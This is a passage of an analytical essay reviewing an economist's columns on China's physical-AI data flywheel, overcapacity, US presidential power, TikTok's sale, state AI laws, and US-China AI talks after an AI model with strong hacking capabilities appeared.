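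DJI is an odd example of overcapacity because it holds most of the world market, whereas overcapacity involves many weak firms competing for the same customers. Goujon and colleagues trace its rise to Shenzhen's dense network of component suppliers, which let it redesign products quickly and cut costs. Industrial clusters may also explain part of the EV boom. If so, Zhang gives overcapacity too much credit, and China could keep much of its advantage without the wasted investment.

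Chinese policymakers also appear to be pursuing this outcome. In *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) write that Beijing expects true AI dominance to come from machines that can act autonomously in the physical world.

### The state as platform

In a March 2026 column, Zhang and S. Alex Yang described the Chinese system as more deliberate than it would seem if useful data were just a by-product of overcapacity. Interest.co.nz ran the column under the headline that China's approach to scaling AI could determine who wins the global tech race. Zhang and Yang point out that most of the leading firms in EVs, batteries, solar power and AI are private, so central planning is a poor description. They compare the state to a platform company such as Apple or Nvidia, which builds the system in which other firms compete and sets the terms.

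The Chinese state chooses strategic priorities, opens zones for experiments, helps companies win public contracts, coordinates technical standards and provides regulatory support. For AI, it has also issued guidelines on training data and is connecting data centres into a national computing grid to ease the chip shortage. Many private companies then enter the favoured markets. The state doesn't judge success mainly by company profits, so it can tolerate competition that leaves companies with almost none. BYD became the world's largest EV maker during a price war that squeezed its profits, and China controls more than 80% of the solar-panel supply chain although many of its solar firms are struggling.

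Yang and Zhang say that the value "accrues at the system level" as lower costs, integrated supply chains, faster learning and wider adoption. The comparison with Apple does not hold here, because Apple takes a share of its developers' sales and makes large profits. Much of the value that Chinese firms give up goes to their customers, some of them abroad. For example, a German household with cheap Chinese solar panels benefits from the price war. China mainly keeps the know-how and the supply chain.

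The column calls the loop at the end of the electric-car argument a "data flywheel", in which products in use yield data, the data improve the products, and better products are used more widely. Three policies are supposed to speed it up. Pilot programmes put machines into service early. Baidu received the first permits for fully driverless commercial taxis in 2022, and within three years Chinese companies were running robotaxis in more than 20 Chinese cities and had expanded abroad. Common standards make data from different manufacturers compatible, and the authorities have brought together more than 120 companies and institutions to write them for humanoid robots. New limits on exporting car data make it harder for foreign companies to train their models on Chinese roads, and Tesla has had to delay its driver-assistance system in China as a result.

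The export limits protect Chinese companies from a rival but do not improve their own systems. The limits could also hurt Chinese companies if other countries imposed similar ones, since Chinese robotaxi firms now operate in Europe and the Middle East and would want to bring their data home.

### Data, money and the curbs on competition

The weakest part of Zhang's argument is the claim that more data leads to better systems, which she asserts more than she demonstrates. Her figures count cars, drones, robots and deliveries, but they don't measure whether the software in these machines has improved, or whether it improved because of the data. Most ordinary driving is alike, and a carmaker learns most from the rare moments when something goes wrong. It has to find those moments, label them and train on them, which takes engineers and computing power. Huawei's driver-assistance system has gathered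 10 billion kilometres of driving data, but this evidently hasn't spared the company from spending heavily on computing, since it has committed 80 billion yuan over five years to computing for training and testing the system, according to the website Observatory Agent Phenomenology.

Robotaxis provide better evidence, since a company can remove the driver only if the system works reasonably well. But robotaxi companies run their own fleets, so their progress supports Yang and Zhang's point about pilot zones more than Zhang's point about cheap family cars. Industrial robots fit Zhang's argument least well, because many repeat a fixed movement thousands of times a day and produce little data that would teach another robot a new task. According to SCSP's *The Robotics Data Gap* (2026), China established more than 40 government-backed robot training centres in 2025. It would hardly need them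 if its factory robots already produced the right data.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, takes the flywheel seriously. Its paper *Two Loops* (2026) describes a "physical loop" in which Chinese factories generate proprietary data as they adopt AI, and argues that export controls on chips are badly suited to stopping it. In August 2026 the commission added that China's wider effort to trade data faced two problems, low-quality data and private firms' reluctance to take part. Zhang's own account would lead one to expect the second problem, because the fierce competition that puts many machines into use also divides the data among rivals who have every reason not to share it.

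Another difficulty is that Chinese AI companies are under significant financial pressure, as Yang and Zhang acknowledge, and thin margins leave little to spend on research. Many release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This spreads the technology quickly but earns little. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term contest between open and closed models as a question of economics more than ability, because attracting more investment takes real revenue. Goujon and colleagues report that some Chinese developers have begun to demand separate agreements from large commercial users. If this spreads, the models will earn more but lose some of the openness that made them popular.

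State banks and funds can keep unprofitable companies in business for a long time, as they did in solar power. But solar firms had to learn to make one product cheaply, whereas AI developers have to keep paying for new and larger training runs. It is also unclear whether state investment would be efficient, which Zhang called a "question mark" in 2024.

Yang and Zhang mention Beijing's occasional efforts to curb "excessive competition" only as a sign of how intense the competition is, and do not discuss how the curbs would affect the flywheel. If the government stops companies from cutting prices, fewer people will buy cars and carmakers may start charging for driver assistance, so less data will come in. If it pushes weak firms to merge or close, the survivors will have larger fleets, more data each and more money for training, which could strengthen the flywheel. Millions of equipped cars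 would stay on the road in either case. An abrupt intervention of the kind Zhang described in the tech crackdown is a greater danger.

### Guo and Xu's objection

Di Guo and Chenggang Xu, both at Stanford University, reject this idea in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026). They argue that an industrial revolution needs a long series of innovations, and people and companies rich enough to keep buying them. High American wages give employers there good reason to automate. China has weak demand, too many factories, high unemployment and falling prices, all of which make each other worse. Household incomes stay low because the state controls key resources and directs capital into its own projects. Guo and Xu argue that AI cannot fix this because the cause lies in China's political institutions.

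They also find that China lags in the inputs to AI. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%. Censorship limits Chinese data, and agencies do not share what they have. Revenue is low because Chinese companies offer their models cheaply or for free, and DeepSeek learns little from people who download its model and run it themselves. They note that the breakthrough Zhang celebrated hurt Nvidia's valuation for only a few days and that American models kept improving with more computing power.

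Zhang and the economists Guo and Xu all describe a Chinese economy that builds too much and earns too little, but they draw different conclusions from it. Zhang thinks the surplus makes machines cheap enough to be widely used, while Guo and Xu think it shows that too few people can afford to buy things. They are partly answering different questions, because a country can gain a great deal from a technology without leading the revolution that produced it.

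The evidence on robots supports Zhang. China is installing half of the world's industrial robots, which it would not be doing if low wages and weak demand prevented automation. Guo and Xu's claim that no industrial revolution has begun outside "advanced democratic capitalism" is also shaky, since few people in Britain could vote when the first one began. Their figures on users leave out ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which had 324 million monthly users in June 2026 by Goujon and colleagues' count, compared with almost 995 million for ChatGPT.

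Their point about demand is harder to dismiss over a longer period, because workers replaced by robots have less to spend. PBS News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) reported that AI was beginning to reshape the Chinese job market, and that some economists thought the state policies behind it might weaken the economy. China can sell its surplus abroad instead, but only while other countries allow the imports. Goujon and colleagues consider this the decisive condition. If the rich democracies shut Chinese connected devices out of their networks, China could end up with "stranded excess capacity". Zhang warned of trade barriers in 2024, but her 2026 overcapacity column mentions trade friction only as a drawback of China's growth model, not as a threat to its AI advantage.

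### What each country leads in

Goujon and colleagues also give the most detailed comparison of the two countries. They converted market shares in eight layers of technology into scores from 0 to 4. "Other G7+" covers America's G7 partners, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan and a few others.

| Layer | US | Other G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
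| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The scores fit well with Zhang's account of each country's strengths. The United States leads in cloud computing and software, and China leads in devices and the materials that go into them. Goujon and colleagues cite an estimate that, without Chinese parts, the cost of Tesla's second-generation Optimus robot would rise from $46,000 to $131,000. China scores high on models because its open-weight models are popular, though they still trail in quality.

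How far China trails depends on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on 3 December 2026 and found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had matched a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Goujon and colleagues, looking at Chinese models since 2023, give a range of three to fourteen months. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. A fair estimate is that in late 2026 Chinese models were about three months behind the best public American ones, and perhaps further behind in actual use. Raschka also notes that labs may have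 reached these scores earlier in private, so the gap with unreleased models could be larger.

Zhang was right that containment would not keep Chinese AI far behind, although "a matter of time" suggests that China would catch up, which it has not. China is still far behind in chips. The most advanced chips that Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC produce at scale are 7-nanometre. Taiwan's TSMC alone has more than 11 times as much capacity for chips more advanced than that as Huawei and SMIC have for 7-nanometre chips.

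### The conditional conclusion

Yang and Zhang conclude the March column by saying that the United States may well keep its lead if the prize is artificial general intelligence and whoever develops it first takes most of the rewards. But if the value comes from cheap deployment and from learning across many industries, America could build the best models and "still lose the race". They do not say which is more likely, and they add that China's approach risks misguided investment and widespread inefficiency.

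Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China and the United States, is less cautious. He argues that competition in AI has no end point, that models are becoming a cheap commodity, and that the advantage will go to whoever uses them most widely. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) also warns that the United States, which has bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

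But the two halves of the condition are more closely linked than Yang and Zhang suggest, because deployment needs chips too. Beijing wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% of the economy by 2027, and Goujon and colleagues point out that agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need far more data-centre capacity than China has. The most complex and profitable work may also go to the best models. These objections matter less for cars, drones and robots, which can do much of their computing on board, and China already makes them in large numbers. But software and office work depend on data centres, so a country short of advanced chips will find cheap deployment much harder there.

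## Concentrated power as a risk: her arguments about American policy

Zhang argues that China is strong in physical AI because the state can mobilise the economy. She has written just as often about the drawback of such centralised power, which is that its decisions are fast but fragile. Since late 2024 she has also applied this idea to the United States.

### Deflation and bottom-up governance

Besides the tech crackdown, her usual Chinese examples are property reforms, which left lingering economic weakness, and the pandemic, when China kept strict controls until late 2022 and then dropped them abruptly. On 3 December 2022, interest.co.nz reprinted a column in which she and S. Alex Yang proposed a way to loosen the restrictions without causing a nationwide health crisis. The government abandoned most of the restrictions within days.

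Zhang's fullest treatment of the economy is *Governance Reform Is Key to Reviving China's Economy*, an October 2024 column for Project Syndicate. In it she examines why Beijing responded so late to the threat of deflation, a sustained fall in prices, when the warning signs had been apparent for more than a year. She grants that the leaders had legitimate reasons to hesitate. They wanted growth to come from high technology rather than property and infrastructure, and they were still dealing with debts that local governments and state companies had run up under the 2008 stimulus. They also feared that consumer-led growth would lead to a welfare state. So they took modest steps and kept investing in production, which made overcapacity worse. In late September 2024, they announced the biggest stimulus since the pandemic. Chinese shares had their best week since 2008, and Zhang worried that a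 bubble would follow.

She supported the stimulus but thought it would bring only temporary relief. For lasting prosperity, she argued, leaders needed to get accurate information fast enough to correct a policy midway. She also wanted them to return to the method of the first three decades of market reform, when Beijing let local governments test policies suited to their regions. She credited that method with years of double-digit growth.

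Better information would have helped. Local autonomy is a doubtful remedy for deflation, because a province cannot set interest rates or run a national budget. Local governments have not been reliably cautious either. They ran up much of the debt she describes and caused the surplus of electric cars she discusses in her January 2026 column. An official with freedom to experiment and an output target to meet will probably build more. Her proposal would work only if Beijing also changed what it rewards officials for, which the October column does not discuss.

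### American policy towards China

A month later, just after Donald Trump won his second term, Zhang applied the argument to Washington. Her column begins with tweets from August 2019 in which Trump directed American companies to start looking for alternatives to China. Markets fell, and he later softened his stance. Zhang concluded that a president could cut ties with the world's second-largest economy on a whim.

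The Constitution divides authority over foreign relations between the president and Congress, but she thinks the division has largely stopped working. Partisanship and a loss of expertise have weakened Congress. Courts defer to the executive on national security, and when they resist, Congress can quickly restore the president's power, as it did with a 2024 law on TikTok. "National security" has come to cover data flows, supply chains and entire industries. Her examples from Trump's first term and Joe Biden's presidency include sanctions on Huawei, an embargo on advanced chips, 100% tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles, and the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that disproportionately targeted Chinese scientists. Many of the scientists went home, and Huawei recovered with state support. She wrote that power concentrated in the presidency "mirrors the Chinese governance model"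 and that the United States risked "becoming defined by what it opposes".

These examples are clearer evidence of a hard line than of the effects of concentrated power. Presidents from two parties pursued similar policies, and Zhang herself says both parties favour them, so a stronger Congress might have been just as tough.

She also expected "increasingly extreme measures" in Trump's second term, but events have been more mixed. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang describes severe confrontations in spring 2025, but six months of de-escalation by May 2026. That May, the administration cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called this dangerous, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. In November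 the Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips again, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Zhang was right to expect sudden turns, but some went in China's favour, and Schumer wanted a harder line on the H200 than the president.

### TikTok

The 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Zhang's column in the Taipei Times that month was about Americans' unexpected move to the Chinese app Xiaohongshu. The app had gained 700,000 American users in two days, most of them leaving TikTok in defiance of the ban.

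These users were now worse off by the government's own reasoning. TikTok says it stores American data in the United States, and Oracle monitors its algorithm. Xiaohongshu stores its data in China and follows Chinese content rules. If Washington banned it too, users would move to a third app, and the United States would gradually build its own "Great Firewall", which people could evade with virtual private networks as they do in China. Trump could not easily reverse course, because only Congress could repeal the law and refusing to enforce it would raise doubts about the rule of law. A forced sale needed Beijing's consent because China had restricted exports of recommendation algorithms in 2020.

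Zhang ends by calling the saga a warning about too much presidential power. The ban itself is poor evidence for that, because Congress passed it, Biden signed it and the Supreme Court upheld it. Its enforcement is better evidence, because Trump in effect decided alone when and how the statute would apply. He extended the deadline four times and then, in September 2025, approved a sale by executive order.

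She examined the terms of the sale in another column for the Taipei Times that autumn. Oracle and other American investors would own 80% of a new company, Americans would hold six of its seven board seats, and all data on American users would stay on Oracle's servers in Texas. ByteDance would keep just under 20% but would still be the largest single shareholder. It would also keep the intellectual property in the algorithm and license a copy to the new company, which would retrain it on American data.

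Zhang objected that an algorithm, unlike a house, cannot be sold once and for all, because it needs constant retraining and engineering work. The American copy would learn only from American users, so it would fall behind unless ByteDance sent updates. Each update would need Chinese export approval, which Beijing could delay in a dispute over Taiwan, tariffs or chips. She concluded that the Trump administration had "simply traded one vulnerability for another".

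The sale went through in January 2026 along similar lines. *Old Scripts, New Platforms* (Jang and MehChu, 2026) describes a joint venture under an Oracle-led investor group, in which Oracle oversees security and the venture retrains the code on American data. Retraining reduces the dependence Zhang described but does not end it if the venture still needs ByteDance's improvements.

Even so, she overstates Beijing's leverage. China is unlikely to win concessions on Taiwan by threatening to withhold TikTok's updates. If it did withhold them, American users would get duller recommendations and the investors would lose money. Zhang herself says that a less addictive TikTok might be good for American teenagers.

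Jang and MehChu regard the security case against TikTok as a revival of old anti-Asian prejudice. They see a different danger in the sale, which they argue has made it easier for agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement to track people. They point out that Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is a close ally of Trump. Their concern about the American executive branch is closer to Zhang's warnings about presidential power than her own column on the deal, which is mostly about China's leverage.

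### The case for state AI laws

Zhang thinks the United States still has the protection against large errors in AI regulation that it has lost in foreign policy. Her November 2025 column, reprinted in the Dhaka Courier, disputes the common view that Trump was deregulating AI. He had rescinded Biden's executive orders, but states and courts could still act. By October, lawmakers in 42 states had introduced 210 bills on private companies' use of AI. California had passed rules for companion chatbots and banned algorithmic price-fixing, Illinois had banned AI therapy without a licensed professional, and Tennessee had regulated voice cloning. Earlier that year, congressional Republicans had tried to use federal law to override all state AI laws for ten years, but they failed after states and civil society groups objected.

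Supporters of pre-emption say that fifty states could produce fifty sets of rules. Zhang calls this a caricature, because companies tend to adopt the strictest workable standard everywhere, as they did with California's car emissions rules. She adds that states can try different rules and copy what works. States also compete for investment, which discourages heavy-handed laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have placed heavy duties on developers of the most advanced models, and the state later adopted a narrower transparency law. China can impose and lift controls faster, but Zhang thinks its system is fragile as a result. She considers decentralisation one of America's most important competitive advantages.

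In this argument, companies converge on the strictest state's rules, while states relax their rules to compete for investment. These effects conflict, but both can happen if competition first limits what California is willing to enact and companies then apply whatever it enacts across the country. One veto is not enough to show that competition limits California in this way. The effect is also weak for a law that covers everyone who does business with Californians, because a company cannot escape such a law by moving its offices to Texas.

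Convergence also interferes with policy experiments, because if companies follow California's rule everywhere, nobody finds out how a milder rule would have worked. States can learn from one another only where companies behave differently from state to state, which is also where compliance costs the most.

Zhang concedes that a patchwork of state laws raises these costs, especially for small companies. Convergence may increase their burden, since a start-up in a lenient state ends up meeting the strictest state's standard. In 2021 Zhang objected to China's privacy law, saying it burdened small companies. Many of the state laws she lists cover separate subjects, such as therapy, rents and cloned voices. They rarely conflict, but a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot must track all of them.

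The Chinese democracy activist Jianli Yang argued for federal leadership in The National Interest in July 2025. He wrote that concerns about American innovation would be far less urgent without the rivalry with China, which states can do little about. In his view, people abroad will adopt American AI only if they trust it, so Washington should set clear national standards for safety and privacy while leaving room for research. Much of what Zhang wants is compatible with this, because she would accept federal minimum standards as long as states could go further. Her argument is strongest for harms to consumers, which states have long regulated, and weaker for the security of the most advanced models, where a failure in one state would affect the whole country.

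Another objection is that China is less centralised than her contrast implies. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu finds that China and the United States are both moving towards fragmented AI governance. China's central government keeps more authority, but its local governments have played a pivotal role in carrying out AI policies and experimenting with them. Wu also finds that technology companies in both countries act as co-regulators and exploit differences between jurisdictions. On this view, competition for investment is partly a way for companies to get the rules they want, and SB 1047 could be an example. Wu's findings also complicate Zhang's October 2024 column, because some of the local experimentation she wanted China to restore was still happening in AI.

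Zhang expected AI regulation to follow the course of American privacy law. A federal privacy bill won overwhelming support in a House committee in 2022 but stalled because Democratic states wanted a minimum standard they could exceed, while businesses opposed any law that left stricter state rules in place. She presents this as part of a resilient system, but the deadlock has also left Americans with different privacy rights depending on where they live.

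In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws, but it lets the president pursue through litigation what Congress had declined to enact. Zhang had warned about this kind of shift towards executive power in foreign policy. By early December 2026 Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Zhang had said that Congress could avoid a repeat of the privacy deadlock with a bill that left stronger state laws in place.

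### Claude Mythos Preview and the call for talks

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model extraordinarily good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly called it a breakthrough that could help keep America ahead of China. S. Alex Yang and Zhang replied in *The global AI threat has arrived* (2026) that being first does not make a country safe.

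They compare cyberattacks with America's war against Iran, then about six weeks old. The United States and its allies had to protect bases, ports, oil fields and data centres across the Gulf, while Iran only had to close the Strait of Hormuz. Likewise, a defender has to find and fix every flaw, while a hacker needs only one. Even an inferior model might find a flaw that Mythos had missed.

Repair is also slow, and Yang and Zhang think this may be the decisive problem. An attacker with AI can strike immediately and at scale, while a company has to find money in an annual budget, wait for a small security team and get approval for the change. Updating old software can take years.

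Finally, damage spreads through trade. If an attack shut down China's energy system, its factories would stop as they did in the COVID-19 lockdowns, and the rest of the world would soon run short of medicines and industrial parts. Securing only American companies would not protect the American economy. Yang and Zhang thought the prospect of "mutual assured economic disruption" gave both governments reason to negotiate, and they wanted the subject at the top of the agenda when Trump met Xi Jinping in May.

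The comparison with Iran is only partly apt, because each interceptor missile stops one drone, whereas a software company can write a fix once and send it to every customer. Defenders can also use the same models to search for flaws, and in this case they had the models first. The argument about slow institutions still holds, because a fix does nothing until someone installs it. The danger is therefore greatest in the months or years after such models arrive and before repairs are complete.

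The argument about trade also has a gap. Criminals, unlike China, have little to lose from global disruption, and in Yang and Zhang's own example Iran used disruption as a weapon. A bargain between Washington and Beijing would restrain neither criminals nor Iran unless it also limited who could get the models.

Yang and Zhang expected similar abilities to "proliferate widely and rapidly", and this has largely happened. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, but it still scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot made the model available to download in November, less than seven months after the column. One test score does not prove that it matches Mythos Preview against real systems. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi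 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said, also in November, that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, but he was also arguing for keeping America's lead.

### What the two governments agreed

The May summit in Beijing produced no signed agreement on AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web. But Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, thought Mythos had changed the conversation. Chinese officials had at first treated it as American hype, but then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them and leave Chinese networks exposed. This supports Yang and Zhang's claim that both sides had a reason to talk, although Beijing's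 fear was more about its own networks than about world trade.

At their next meeting, in Washington in September, the two governments went further, setting up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree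 a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first spoke of "any military decisions" but then only of "major" operations.

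An alert channel could help stop a cyberattack from turning into a wider conflict, but it would not speed up the repairs that worried Yang and Zhang. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, addressed their concern more directly in the DigiChina forum, where he suggested that Washington consider letting China share in the defensive use of such models. Neither government has announced such an arrangement.

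The talks also depend on the concentration of power that Zhang criticises. Because American policy towards China rests so heavily with the president, Trump could agree to a dialogue quickly, and he or a successor could abandon it just as quickly. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
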